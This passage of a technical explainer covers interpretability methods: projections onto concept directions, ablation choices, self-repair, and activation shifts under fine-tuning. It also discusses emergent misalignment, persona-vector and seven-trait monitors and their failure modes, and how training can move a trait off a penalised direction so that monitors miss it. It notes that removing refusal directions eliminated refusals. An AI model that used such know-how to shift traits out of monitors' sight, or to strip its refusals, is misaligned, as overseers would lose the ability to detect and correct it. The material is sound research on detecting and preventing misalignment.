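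Scherbakov and colleagues split the concept directions for 259 pairs of opposite concepts into the differences contributed by the embedding, the attention layers and the MLP layers. In Qwen3-8B, the typical MLP write pointed against the concept direction from layer 8 to layer 21 and along it from layer 22. A control suggests that the opposition in the middle layers is not specific to the concepts. The researchers shifted activations a short way along various directions and measured how much the MLP output opposed each shift. At layer 10, the typical response was −0.19 times the shift for concept directions and −0.34 times the shift for random ones. The middle MLP layers dampen most directions, and they dampen concepts less than random directions, so a negative projection needs to be compared with a baseline before it counts as opposition to a particular concept.

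The result also depends on which layer the direction comes from. For the figures above, Scherbakov and colleagues used the direction at each layer's input. When they used the direction from the end of the model instead, the MLP writes' alignment became positive at layer 19, so layers 19 to 21 supported the concepts by this measure but opposed them by the first.

Refusal research has also found mixed signs. Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) report in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* that some MLP layers write against the refusal direction.

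### Removing only the part along the direction

In linear algebra, "component" also means the part of a vector that lies along a given direction. Removing that part is a different operation from deleting a head or a layer. For a direction v of length 1, projecting it out of an activation h produces the edit

Δ = −(h · v)v

When an edit removes a state's component along the concept direction v, its alignment is −1 if h · v was positive and +1 if it was negative, as in the earlier two-entry example. The alignment gives only the sign of h · v, so the useful number is the length of the edit, |h · v|.

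Average alignment can hide differences in direction between prompts. If 80 of 100 prompts start with a positive component along the concept direction and 20 with a negative one, removing that component produces 80 edits that point directly away from the concept and 20 that point directly toward it. The average alignment is −0.6, which could be mistaken for moderate alignment on every prompt.

Researchers can also project v out of one component's output and keep the rest. For the output (3, 0, 4), this gives the edit (−3, 0, 0), whereas deleting the whole output gives (−3, 0, −4). Both edits lower the projection onto v by 3, but the full deletion also removes the 4 in the third entry, which is unrelated to the concept.

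If an edit has negative alignment with v, removing its component along v raises the projection compared with the full edit, but only back to its value in the unedited model. For example, the edit Δ = (−2, 1, 2) has an alignment of −0.67 with v and lowers the projection by 2. Removing its component along v leaves (0, 1, 2), which doesn't change the projection. If v represents honesty, the claim that trimming "moved the model toward honesty" is therefore true only in comparison with the full edit.

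Trimming can also affect related concepts. Let w = (0.6, 0.8, 0) be the direction of a second concept, which has a cosine of 0.6 with v. The projection on w is −0.4 for the full edit and +0.8 for the trimmed edit. Removing the push away from the first concept has turned a small move away from the second into a larger move toward it.

The same arithmetic applies when someone deletes a claim from a written description of the state or switches off a learned feature. A projection of zero does not guarantee in any of these cases that the concept stops affecting the model's behaviour, even after a method as thorough as LEACE.

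### Zero or an average

Projecting out a direction sets the projection to zero, which makes sense as removal only if zero means that the concept is absent. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, point out that it often doesn't. Typical activations can be far from the zero vector, and the usual level of most behaviours is not "none". They therefore measure from a reference activation h₀, such as the average over prompts without the concept:

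h′ = h − (h · v)v + (h₀ · v)v

The resulting edit is −((h − h₀) · v)v, so its sign depends on which side of the reference the state started.

Suppose prompts without the concept have an average projection of 4 and prompts with it average 10. A text with a projection of 3 contains slightly less of the concept than an ordinary text without it. Setting its projection to zero lowers it by 3 and has an alignment of −1, while setting it to the reference of 4 raises it by 1 and has an alignment of +1. Zero is also well outside the range between the two averages, and Marshall and colleagues warn that the edited vector is not guaranteed to end up anywhere meaningful.

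The same choice arises when researchers delete a whole component. *Thinking Sparks! (2025)* separates a head's output c into its average μ over a reference set and its variation around that average. Replacing c with zero removes both, which is an edit of −c, while replacing it with μ removes only the variation, which is an edit of μ − c. If the output's projection onto the concept direction is −1 on one prompt and −3 on average, replacing the output with zero raises the projection by 1, while replacing it with μ lowers the projection by 2.

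Over the prompts used to compute μ, the edits μ − c average exactly zero. Replacement by an average therefore can't show whether a component supports a concept in general, only on which prompts it does so more than usual. If μ comes from two contrast sets of equal size, the average edit on the positive set is

−(c₊ − c₋) / 2

where c₊ and c₋ are the component's average outputs on the positive and negative sets. This is half the component's contribution to the mean difference, with the sign reversed.

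A component's output can also be replaced with its output from a different prompt, which is called resampling. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) groups resampling with zero and average replacement as methods that remove the component's output completely. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value to the model, and lists another option, which is to insert the constant that harms the model's predictions least.

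The effect of the replacement value depends on the experiment. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) compares zero, average and resampled replacements. When the experiment removed the components identified as important, the results differed by at most seven percentage points across the three methods. When it kept only those components and replaced everything else, the model's prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros, 5% with averages and 3% with resampling. The paper attributes the advantage of zeros to components that oppose the prediction. Zeroing the rest of the model removes them too, so the predicted token can score higher than in the intact model.

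Zeroing can strengthen a signal it is supposed to remove. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on a true statement and 3 on a matching false one. The midpoint, 4, carries no information about truth. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) measures every replacement on a scale λ, where 1 is the neuron's normal value for the prompt, 0 is the midpoint and −1 is its value on the opposite statement. Setting this neuron to zero gives λ = −4 on the true statement, so it signals "false" four times as strongly as it normally does on the false one. On the false statement, zeroing gives λ = +4, which exaggerates the correct signal. Replacing activations with their average over a balanced set of statements gives a λ near 0 overall, but λ can be far from 0 for individual pairs.

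### Heads that lower the score of a likely answer

Deleting a component that writes against a direction does not always improve the model. One example is L10H7, an attention head in GPT-2 Small. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) illustrates what the head does with the phrase "All's fair in love and". Earlier parts of the model predict "love" because the word has already appeared. The head attends to that earlier "love" and lowers the word's score, which makes "war" more likely.

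McDougall and colleagues tested this explanation by removing everything the head does except copy suppression. Copy suppression alone preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on predictions across ordinary web text. It also explains the heads that consistently favoured the wrong answer in earlier studies of narrow tasks. The head has a negative projection on the token it suppresses, but the model predicts text better with the head than without it.

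In other cases, deleting a component that opposes the correct answer does help. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, gave three small Pythia models (410 million to 1.4 billion parameters) four examples of a hidden rule and asked them to apply it. The rule might label a pair of digits A if their sum is more than 7 and B otherwise. The direction was the difference between the output vectors for the correct and incorrect labels, so it depended on the prompt. Wang selected heads partly by their projections on this direction, then tested their direct effects using pairs of prompts that ended in the same question but demonstrated different rules. "Writer" heads supported the correct answer and "canceller" heads opposed it.

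Wang then deleted each group on 500 new prompts, in six combinations of model and type of rule. Zeroing the cancellers raised the log-odds of the correct answer by 0.13 to 0.29, which multiplies the odds by about 1.14 to 1.34. Accuracy rose by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. Zeroing the writers lowered the log-odds by 0.25 to 0.99. The signs found on one set of prompts predicted the average effects of deletion on another. However, the models were not good at the task and got only 55 to 61% of answers right before any deletion.

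Several of Wang's other results show how easily the sign can be lost or change:

- In the smallest model, on one type of rule, zeroing the writers changed the log-odds by −0.25 and zeroing the cancellers changed them by +0.29. Zeroing both changed them by almost nothing, which could have passed for evidence that neither group mattered.
- Choosing the 20 heads with the largest effects regardless of sign found 9 of 14 cancellers but only 1 of 27 writers on one type of rule. On the other type, it found 16 of 27 writers and 1 of 13 cancellers.
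- Zeroing the writers in the 1-billion-parameter model on the second type of rule cut accuracy from 54.6% to 31.2%. Replacing them with their averages raised it to 63.4%, although the average log-odds of the correct answer fell in both cases.
- Some heads changed roles between tasks. Zeroing one group of cancellers lowered the score of the correct answer by 1.56 when the task was to supply antonyms.

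A canceller is therefore a canceller for a particular model, task and measure.

A component can also have the expected negative sign without accounting for most of the suppression. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct not to use a particular word, such as "Paris" when asked for the capital of France. On prompts where the model would otherwise have said the word at least 80% of the time, attention in the last layer lowered the word's logit by 1.2 when the model avoided the word and by 0.8 when it failed to. The MLP in the same layer raised the logit by 9.7 when the model avoided the word and by 12.4 when it failed to. Attention therefore accounts for only about an eighth of the difference between success and failure at that layer. The rest comes from the MLP, which promotes the forbidden word in both cases, but less when the model avoids it.

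Rana also replaced parts of the model's state with their values from a run without the instruction. When the model had obeyed the instruction, replacing the whole activation in the last layer raised the probability of the forbidden word by 0.38. Replacing the attention output of any single layer changed the probability by at most 0.10. Deleting only the components with negative projections would therefore miss much of the mechanism.

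### Using the sign to edit weights

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, turn component alignments into permanent changes to a model's weights. For each layer's attention and MLP outputs, they compute a mean difference v between responses that show a desired behaviour and responses that don't. They then score every attention head and MLP neuron by the cosine g between v and the component's average output. Their method reinforces components with positive scores, suppresses those with negative scores and leaves those with scores near zero alone. The strength of each edit is

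λ = sign(g) × max(|g| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α))

where ρ and α are settings that control the size and number of the edits. With ρ = 0.5 and α = 0.4, for example, a component with a score of 0.1 gets no edit, and one with a score of −0.35 gets λ = −0.5.

If v has length 1 and W is the component's weight matrix, the edit works out to multiplying the component's projection on v by

1 + λ / ‖Wᵀv‖

and leaving the rest of its output unchanged. If ‖Wᵀv‖ is 1, λ = −0.5 halves the component's push against the behaviour. A value of −1 would remove the push, which is the same as projecting v out of the component's output, and anything below −1 would turn it into support.

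Sun and colleagues compared their method with three ways of steering activations. At equal performance on unrelated tasks, it outperformed the strongest of them by 17.2% on resisting attempts to bypass safety training, 9.8% on truthfulness and 12.2% on shortening the model's reasoning. The edits for safety and truthfulness were mostly to a few attention heads, while those for shorter reasoning were spread over MLP neurons in many layers. These results suggest that the alignment scores help in deciding where to edit. But they don't show how much the sign of the scores contributes, because the method also selects which inputs trigger each edit and tunes its settings on validation data.

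### Why the effect can differ later in the model

#### Compensation

Suppose a component adds 3 to the projection and a later one subtracts half of what the first one added. If everything else adds 1, the final projection is 3 − 1.5 + 1 = 2.5. Deleting the first component lowers the projection by 3 at that point but by only 1.5 at the end, because the later component then has nothing to subtract. If the later component subtracted 1.2 times the first one's contribution, deleting the first would raise the final projection.

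Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. McDougall and colleagues studied it in GPT-2 Small, using sentences where the model must predict who received something. When they deleted three heads that copy the right name to the output, later components made up for part of the loss. Copy-suppression heads accounted for 39% of the compensation, because they suppressed the name less once it was predicted less strongly. Backup heads, which had not opposed the name before, began to support it.

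*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) separates released suppression (remaining components oppose the answer less) from extra support (remaining components favor it more) in GPT-2 XL. When ten heads were deleted, the rest of the model recovered 0.97 logits, 0.51 of which came from extra support. With twenty or more heads deleted, extra support was at least twice as large as released suppression. Compensation also occurred in a Pythia model whose heads were still active but had been damaged by storing their weights at low precision.

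Ahmad and colleagues argue that such components do not switch on in response to damage. They studied true-or-false judgments in four models, in each of which one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the answer. The researchers varied the signal λ from these core neurons and measured how much other units contributed to the correct answer. Between λ = −1 and λ = 1, the contributions followed straight lines:

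contribution = a + γλ

For a unit with a = 0.5 and γ = −0.8, the contribution is −0.3 in the intact model and +0.5 after the signal is removed. The unit switches from opposing the answer to supporting it, although the unit itself is unchanged. Of the 81 units tested, 52 had a reliably negative slope and 16 a reliably positive one. Lines fitted to three signal strengths also predicted the contributions at intermediate strengths fairly well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91.

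This is compatible with the results from GPT-2 XL. A negative slope requires only that a unit contribute more as the signal weakens, so it covers backup heads as well as heads that stop suppressing. Ahmad and colleagues studied only one task and chose units whose output vectors promoted or suppressed words related to truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

The cosine between a core neuron's write direction and a later unit's read direction predicted the size of the slope fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models, but it did not predict the sign. Researchers therefore have to delete a component to find out whether later ones will amplify or offset the loss, even when they have the model's weights.

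#### Normalisation

Most models rescale the residual stream activation to a standard size before each layer and again before the final prediction. Deleting a long output vector shortens the activation, so the rescaling enlarges everything that remains.

If one component wrote (0.5, 0, 4) of the earlier activation (2.5, 2, 4), its output has a small positive projection on v, and deleting it lowers the activation's projection from 2.5 to 2. The deletion also shortens the activation from 5.1 to 2.8, so the projection after rescaling to length 1 rises from 0.49 to 0.71. The next layer therefore receives a stronger concept signal, even though the deleted component had contributed to it.

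Studies disagree about how much rescaling contributes to compensation. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda attributed part of the self-repair they saw after deletions to rescaling. Ahmad and colleagues found that it explained at most 4.5% of the compensation in their true-or-false task, but they swapped the core neurons' values instead of deleting them, which doesn't necessarily shorten the activation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests deletions in GPT-2 Small with the rescaling fixed at its original values. Backup heads stood out slightly more clearly than when the rescaling could change, so rescaling had not created them. Attribution studies often treat the final rescaling as fixed, as Rana did, which is reasonable for short outputs but riskier for long ones.

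#### Other concepts in the same output

The output (3, 0, 4) has 64% of its squared length perpendicular to v. If deleting this output changes the model's behaviour, the loss of the 4 in the third entry may be responsible. A researcher can test this by running the model three more times, removing first the whole output, then only its part along v, then only the rest. If removing the part along v reproduces the change in behaviour and removing the rest doesn't, the concept direction is the likely cause.

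### Testing a deletion

A negative alignment of the removal edit gives a prediction that researchers can check:

1. Compute the component's projection and alignment on prompts that played no part in building v.
2. Delete the component and confirm that the projection at that point changes by exactly −c · v. If it doesn't, there is an error in the code or in the choice of layer or token.
3. Measure the projection again at several later layers, using a direction computed at each of those layers.
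4. Measure how often the model's responses show the concept, along with its performance on an unrelated task.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with norm-matched random controls, which subtract random vectors as long as c at the same place.
6. Repeat the deletion with an average in place of zero.

Suppose a component's projection is 3, and deleting the component lowers the total projection by 3 at that point but by only 1.4 near the end of the model. The share of responses that show the concept falls from 60% to 35%, compared with 58% under random controls, and the unrelated task is unaffected. This is good evidence that the component was supplying the concept and that later layers made up for about half of the lost projection. If the random controls had also lowered the share to 35%, general damage would explain the result equally well.

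If the projection onto the concept direction recovers fully by the end of the model and behaviour stays the same, the component may still have been supplying the concept, with later components making up for its removal. Removing the component together with the suspected backups can test this. If the projection stays low but behaviour doesn't change, the model may be producing the behaviour in another way. If behaviour changes but the later projections don't, the cause is probably the part of the component's output that lies outside the concept direction.

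Random controls are a weak test for step 2. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, subtracting a random vector of length 5 typically changes the projection by only about 0.08, so almost any component with a clear projection will stand out. Random controls are useful for the later measurements, but they may be too lenient there too, because models tend to dampen random changes. Deleting other components of similar size and depth is a stricter control.

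*Conditional Co-Ablation* uses a control of this kind in its search for backup heads. It compares deleting the three heads known to copy names with deleting 16 other sets of three, chosen from 5,000 because they were at a similar depth and deleting them did similar damage to the model's behaviour. Deleting the name-copying heads identified the known backup heads with an AUROC of about 0.94, compared with about 0.40 for the matched sets, which is slightly worse than guessing.

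## Changes made by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, treated as an edit, is the change in a model's activations on a fixed set of texts, averaged over the set:

Δ = h̄(after) − h̄(before)

Researchers take the change in activations between the original and fine-tuned models, Δ, and project it onto concept directions computed from the original model. Both models must be run on the same texts, because if each model wrote its own answers, Δ would also include the difference between the answers. The "personality vectors" in *Personality Vector* (Sun, Baek and Kim, 2025) are differences between two models' weights, not their activations.

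A direction from the original model is useful only if it still represents the same concept after training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions for character traits, taken from early versions of a model, can still steer the finished one. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a Llama 3.3 70B model that gave misaligned answers 40.7% of the time after training on risky financial advice. Steering it with an honesty vector from the original model lowered this to 21–24%. The paper concludes that training did not rotate the honesty direction, but successful steering is weak evidence for that. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, points out that the early trait directions have a cosine of only about 0.3 with the final ones, so a direction can evidently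 still steer a model after it has become a much less accurate measure of the trait.

### Emergent misalignment

Most research on these shifts concerns emergent misalignment, which is broad bad behaviour that follows narrow training. Jan Betley and colleagues described it in 2025 after training models on 6,000 coding answers with undisclosed security flaws. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, at a rate of 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course.

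Researchers usually have a language model rate each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. Studies use different questions and count incoherent answers differently, so their misalignment rates are not directly comparable.

### Persona vectors as a measure of training

Chen and colleagues used persona vectors, the trait directions described earlier, to study fine-tuning. They found that the shift along a trait's vector during fine-tuning predicts how the model's behaviour will change. They also screened data before training, using a measure based on its projection onto the vector. For example, data that projects strongly onto the sycophancy vector is likely to make the model more sycophantic.

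According to Nadaf, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the correlations they report for monitoring come mostly from differences between types of prompt, and are weaker among prompts of the same type. For example, if half the prompts ask for flattery and half forbid it, projections and flattery will both be higher in the first half. This produces a strong overall correlation even if the two are unrelated within each half. Negative traits also tend to move together, so a shift along the vector for one trait may reflect a change in another.

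### Steering during training

To prevent an unwanted trait, Chen and colleagues add the vector for that trait while the model trains and stop adding it when the model goes into use.

To see why this can work, suppose that fitting the training data requires a projection of 5 on the trait's direction, and the model starts at 1. Ordinary training raises the model's own projection to 5. If the researcher adds 4 throughout training, the total is already 5, so training doesn't raise the model's own projection, which is still 1 when the steering stops. If the researcher subtracts 4 instead, training has to raise the model's own projection to 9 to reach a total of 5, and it stays at 9 after the steering stops.

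Steering a model directly away from a bad trait during training can strengthen the trait. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports this reversal in Qwen2.5 models that were trained on bad medical advice while being steered away from a direction for misaligned behaviour. The steering raised the rate of misaligned answers from 24% to 50% in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 19% to 28% in the 32-billion-parameter model. Both increases held in all three training runs, while random vectors of the same length left the rate at or below its usual level. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that the training process compensated for the steering, but they did not test this separately.

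### Monitoring seven traits at once

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tested whether shifts along several directions can warn of emergent misalignment. From each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they computed mean differences for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, corrigibility, power-seeking, sycophancy and confidence. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and calculated

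Δsₜ = h̄(now) · dₜ − h̄(start) · dₜ

where dₜ is the direction for trait t, scaled to length 1. They divided the shifts by the length of the starting activation, because the models' activations differed in length by a factor of about 80.

The seven directions fall into two groups, with positive average cosines within each group and negative ones between them.

| Model | Among honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness and corrigibility | Among power-seeking, sycophancy and confidence | Between the groups |
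|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.37 | 0.29 | −0.38 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.38 | 0.21 | −0.34 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.24 | 0.01 | −0.20 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.38 | 0.37 | −0.45 |

In Gemma, a change of −1 purely along the harmlessness direction would typically also shift the honesty reading by about −0.4 and the power-seeking reading by about +0.45. Seven readings that all look bad are therefore not independent evidence.

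One axis accounted for 79% of the variance in the shifts at the end of training. It pointed toward less harmlessness and helpfulness and more power-seeking. Some of this follows from the overlap between the directions. When Nghiem and colleagues replaced the shifts with random ones of the same lengths, the leading axis accounted for at most 54% of the variance in 95% of trials.

Movement along this axis does not by itself indicate danger. In Llama and Gemma, training on ordinary maths problems moved the activations in almost the same direction as training on bad medical advice, but less far. The distance moved is not a sufficient indicator either, since two Llama runs ended at the same distance along the axis, but 4% of one's answers were misaligned and 29% of the other's.

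Nghiem and colleagues therefore trained a separate predictor for each model, using runs on four datasets for which they had already measured the rate of misaligned answers. They then tested the predictors on 468 checkpoints (saved versions of the models) from runs on three new datasets. They classed a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its scorable answers were misaligned, and 217 checkpoints met this criterion.

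| Input to the predictor | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms among safe checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Seven traits, random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Seven traits, linear | 16.6% | 21.1% |
| "Evil" persona vector, linear | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Position on the main axis, random forest | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| Length of Δ, random forest | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss, random forest | 47.0% | 15.9% |

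A random forest combines many decision trees, so it can learn thresholds and interactions that a weighted sum cannot. The gap between the first two rows suggests that much of the accuracy came from fitting these patterns to labelled runs. The choice of directions mattered too. A random forest using seven unrelated concepts, such as humour and formality, missed 37% of the dangerous checkpoints, and one using random directions missed 44%. The "evil" vector, which Nghiem and colleagues rebuilt with Chen and colleagues' method, caught nearly all the dangerous checkpoints but raised many false alarms. Using it with a random forest reduced the false alarms to 8% but missed 15% of the dangerous checkpoints.

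The monitor rarely gave advance warning. In the 24 runs that became dangerous, it raised an alarm before the model crossed the 6% threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and later in four. It is still useful as a quick check because it needs only one pass over the prompts and no generated or graded answers.

In a further test, the researchers trained the models on either reckless sports advice or safe answers to the same questions. Training on the safe answers moved Llama 72% as far as training on the reckless ones, but it made at most 0.5% of any model's answers misaligned. The monitor, which was developed without either dataset, raised false alarms on 0.9% of the safe checkpoints and missed 6.2% of the dangerous ones. These results are good evidence that the pattern across the seven traits reflects more than the general effect of training.

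The monitor worked less well when conditions changed:

- Rewording the prompts used to compute the directions raised the share of missed checkpoints from 1.8% to 8.8%, although the ranking of checkpoints hardly changed.
- On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, predictors fitted to the smaller models missed between 35% and 100%. After refitting on the new model, the random forest missed 16%.
- The monitor failed on models that were already misaligned before training began. A shift is measured from the starting point, so it cannot reveal a problem that was already there.

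### How the training method and prompts affect the sign

Nghiem and colleagues fitted their monitor using fine-tuning runs with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. The rank of these matrices limits how complex the change can be. Full fine-tuning updates every weight and can move activations in the opposite direction on the same data.

Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on the insecure code with both LoRA and full fine-tuning. Their direction was the mean difference between activations on misaligned and aligned answers. The cosine between Δ and this direction was +0.17 for LoRA with rank 1, +0.05 for LoRA with rank 64 and −0.10 for full fine-tuning. The share of misaligned answers fell in the same order, from 10.4% to 1.3% to 0.1%. The projections of Δ onto the direction were similar in size for rank 1 (+15.1) and full fine-tuning (−16.1), but full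 fine-tuning moved the activations 1.75 times as far in total, so a smaller share of its movement was along the direction.

The sign seemed to be a good guide to behaviour when measured on the same answers that had defined the direction, which came from models trained with LoRA. When Drake and Eberstadt switched to 200 unrelated answers by the original instruction-tuned model, every cosine for that model became negative. LoRA gave values between −0.03 and −0.08, and full fine-tuning gave −0.21. The order of the values stayed the same, but anyone looking only at the sign would have concluded that LoRA moved the model away from misalignment.

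A fine-tuning shift should be compared with the shift from harmless training by the same method, such as training on secure code. With full fine-tuning, the average cosine was −0.065 for secure code and −0.073 for insecure code, so the negative sign came from the training method and not from the flaws in the code. With LoRA, the first set of answers gave about 0 for secure code and +0.11 for insecure code.

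Even a clear difference from this baseline doesn't guarantee a change in behaviour. In one LoRA run, training on insecure code moved the model 6.6 units along the direction and training on secure code moved it 2.0, but both models gave misaligned answers 0.12% of the time.

### Correcting for chat formatting

When researchers compare a base model with its chat version, they normally give the base model plain text and the chat model prompts inside a chat template, a set of markers showing who is speaking. Nakamura (2026), in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, shows that the resulting difference in activations mixes the effects of safety training with those of formatting.

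Nakamura compares four quantities:

| Comparison | Formula |
|---|---|
| Naive | h_chat(template) − h_base(plain) |
| Template-controlled | h_chat(template) − h_base(template) |
| Formatting only | h_chat(template) − h_chat(plain) |
| Difference-in-differences | template-controlled shift on harmful requests − average template-controlled shift on harmless requests |

Suppose that on harmful requests, the projection on some direction is 9 for the chat model with the template, 4 for the base model with the template and 1 for the base model with plain text. The naive shift is 8 (9 − 1), and the template-controlled shift is 5 (9 − 4). If the template-controlled shift on harmless requests is 3, only 2 of the 5 is specific to harmful requests.

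Nakamura applied this to Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Matching the template cut the number of directions needed to capture 95% of the shifts' squared length by a factor of 2.0 to 3.9, to between 12 and 17. It did not bring the main direction of the shifts closer to the refusal direction (the chat model's mean difference between harmful and harmless requests), but subtracting the shift on harmless requests did.

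| Cosine with the refusal direction, ignoring sign | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Template-controlled | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Difference-in-differences | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.50 |

Part of this improvement is built into the formula. Rearranging the average difference-in-differences gives

(chat model on harmful − chat model on harmless) − (base model on harmful − base model on harmless)

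The first bracket is the refusal direction. If the base model's activations didn't distinguish the two kinds of request, the cosine would be 1 whatever the first bracket represented. Nakamura's experiment on behaviour is also inconclusive, because Nakamura removed directions found using only template control. Removing the top three directions cut Gemma's refusals from 99% to 0%, Qwen's from 96% to 54% and Llama's from 97% to 80%, while removing three random directions had little effect.

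Matching the format is clearly right. Whether to subtract the shift on harmless requests depends on the research question. Emergent misalignment is broad by definition, so it may affect harmless requests as much as harmful ones, in which case subtracting that shift would remove the change a researcher wants to detect. For narrow fine-tuning, the better control is a second model trained on harmless data, as in the secure-code and sports-advice experiments.

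### Removing a persona subspace throughout training

A shift along a direction may accompany emergent misalignment without causing it. To test whether a small set of directions played a causal role, Nadaf prevented Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct from using them while it trained on bad advice.

To find the directions, Nadaf had the original model generate answers under a neutral instruction. Nadaf then ran the model on each answer twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. The answer's words were identical both times, so the difference in activations came from the speaker's description. For each of four domains, including code and sports, four principal directions of these differences formed a persona subspace. On a scale where identical subspaces score 1, the four subspaces overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with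 0.0008 for random ones. This structure was present before any of the harmful training.

Nadaf then projected the shared subspace out of the activations at every step of training.

| Condition | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 27.7% |
| Persona subspace removed from activations | 0.0% |
| Random subspace of the same rank removed | 27.5% |

The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning covers three training runs and 2,100 answers. The control matched the number of directions removed but not how much of the activations lay along them, so removing any subspace that contains a large share of the activations might have the same effect.

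The removal also stopped the model from learning its narrow task, and the share of answers that followed the training data fell from 90% to 0%. Giving reckless advice in one field may be part of the same persona, but Nadaf can't rule out that the model lost the ability to represent any bad character. In a related experiment that Nadaf describes, Drake and Eberstadt removed a single direction while training a model on insecure code. Misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, and the model still learned the coding task.

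When Nadaf removed the subspace after training rather than during it, while the model was generating answers, misalignment fell by only about a third. The subspace therefore seems to matter more for forming the behaviour than for expressing it later.

Applying the same projection to the weight updates had no effect. Nadaf filtered the gradient (the change that training computes for the weights) so that the matrices writing to the residual stream could not update along the subspace. The model still gave misaligned answers 26.6% of the time, compared with 26.7% without the filter. These runs trained fewer matrices than the runs in the table, so each should be compared only with its own control. Even with the filter, what the model's existing components write along the subspace can change, because their inputs can change. Nadaf didn't establish whether this happened.

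Editing the weights after training didn't remove the behaviour either. In one test, Nadaf cleared the persona directions from the matrices that write to the residual stream, then added the persona vector to the activations. The misaligned tendency returned at the same dose of the vector as in the unedited model. When Nadaf extracted the persona directions again, about 97% of their content lay inside the subspace the edit was meant to clear.

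### Why penalising the projection failed

Chen and colleagues also tried adding a penalty to the training loss for any change in the projection on a trait's vector, but the model still acquired the trait. In their explanation, which Nadaf quotes, training led the model to "represent the personality trait using alternative directions in the activation space".

This can happen in the earlier example, where the model reads a concept with r = (1, 1) and a contrast set gives v = (1, 0). Both Δ = (3, 0) and Δ = (0, 3) raise the reading by 3, but only the first is penalised, because the second leaves the projection on v at zero. If the training data reward the trait, training will favour the second change, and the monitor will show no shift.

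Penalising more directions helps, but perhaps only for a while. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, used a sparse autoencoder to find a small set of features that could both cause and repair misalignment in Llama 3.1 8B. Their penalty applied only when training pushed a feature the wrong way. For features that rise with misalignment, it was proportional to

max(z(now) − z(start), 0)²

where z is the feature's strength. The method cut emergent misalignment by up to 95% without preventing the model from learning the narrow task. With longer training, misalignment returned, and the evidence suggested that the model had begun using other features or layers. Nadaf reports that misalignment did not return in a second pass through the data when the persona subspace was projected out completely.

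If nobody trained against a trait's direction, a near-zero shift along it is some evidence that the trait didn't change, provided the measurement could have detected a change. If the training loss penalised the projection onto that direction, a near-zero shift shows mainly that the penalty worked. Choosing among many training runs by their projection creates a milder version of this problem, because it favours runs in which the trait changed along some other direction.

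The direction may also be wrong for the training data. Drake and Eberstadt computed misalignment directions from models trained on code and on medical, financial and sports advice. After they corrected for the uneven variance of the activations, the cosines between these directions ranged from 0.03 to 0.27. They also built a persona vector with Chen and colleagues' method. Adding it to several models induced misalignment, but removing it from a model trained on bad medical advice did not reduce that model's misalignment. Removing the model's own direction cut its misalignment rate from about 21% to 10%. A vector can therefore cause a behaviour when added even if a particular fine-tuned model does not rely on that vector.

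If the shift along the original direction is near zero, a researcher can compute a new direction from the fine-tuned model's good and bad answers, provided it gives enough bad ones, and check whether the shift lies along that. Directions that were not used in training or to choose between runs are a better test than the one used in the penalty. The length of Δ also helps, since a long shift with no projection on any known direction leaves more unexplained than a short one. None of these checks replaces testing the model's answers, including on prompts that resemble the training data, because averages over neutral prompts can miss behaviour that appears only in a particular context.

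## Edits made through written descriptions and learned features

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) translates an activation into English and the English back into a vector, so a researcher can edit a model's state by editing the text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., Anthropic, May 2026) introduced the method, which trains two adapted copies of the language model under study, a verbalizer and a reconstructor. The verbalizer receives a single activation in place of a word's embedding and writes four or five short passages about it. The reconstructor produces a vector from those passages alone. Training rewards the pair for bringing that vector close to the original activation.

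This objective doesn't require the text to be readable or true. The descriptions are in ordinary English because both copies first learn from summaries that Claude wrote, and because a penalty keeps the verbalizer close to that style. The trained NLAs recover 60% to 80% of the variance in activations. Each NLA works at a single layer. It reproduces only an activation's direction, because training scales every activation to length 1.

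### From changed words to an edit

To make an edit, a researcher changes the description z to z′ and runs both through the reconstructor R:

Δ = R(z′) − R(z)

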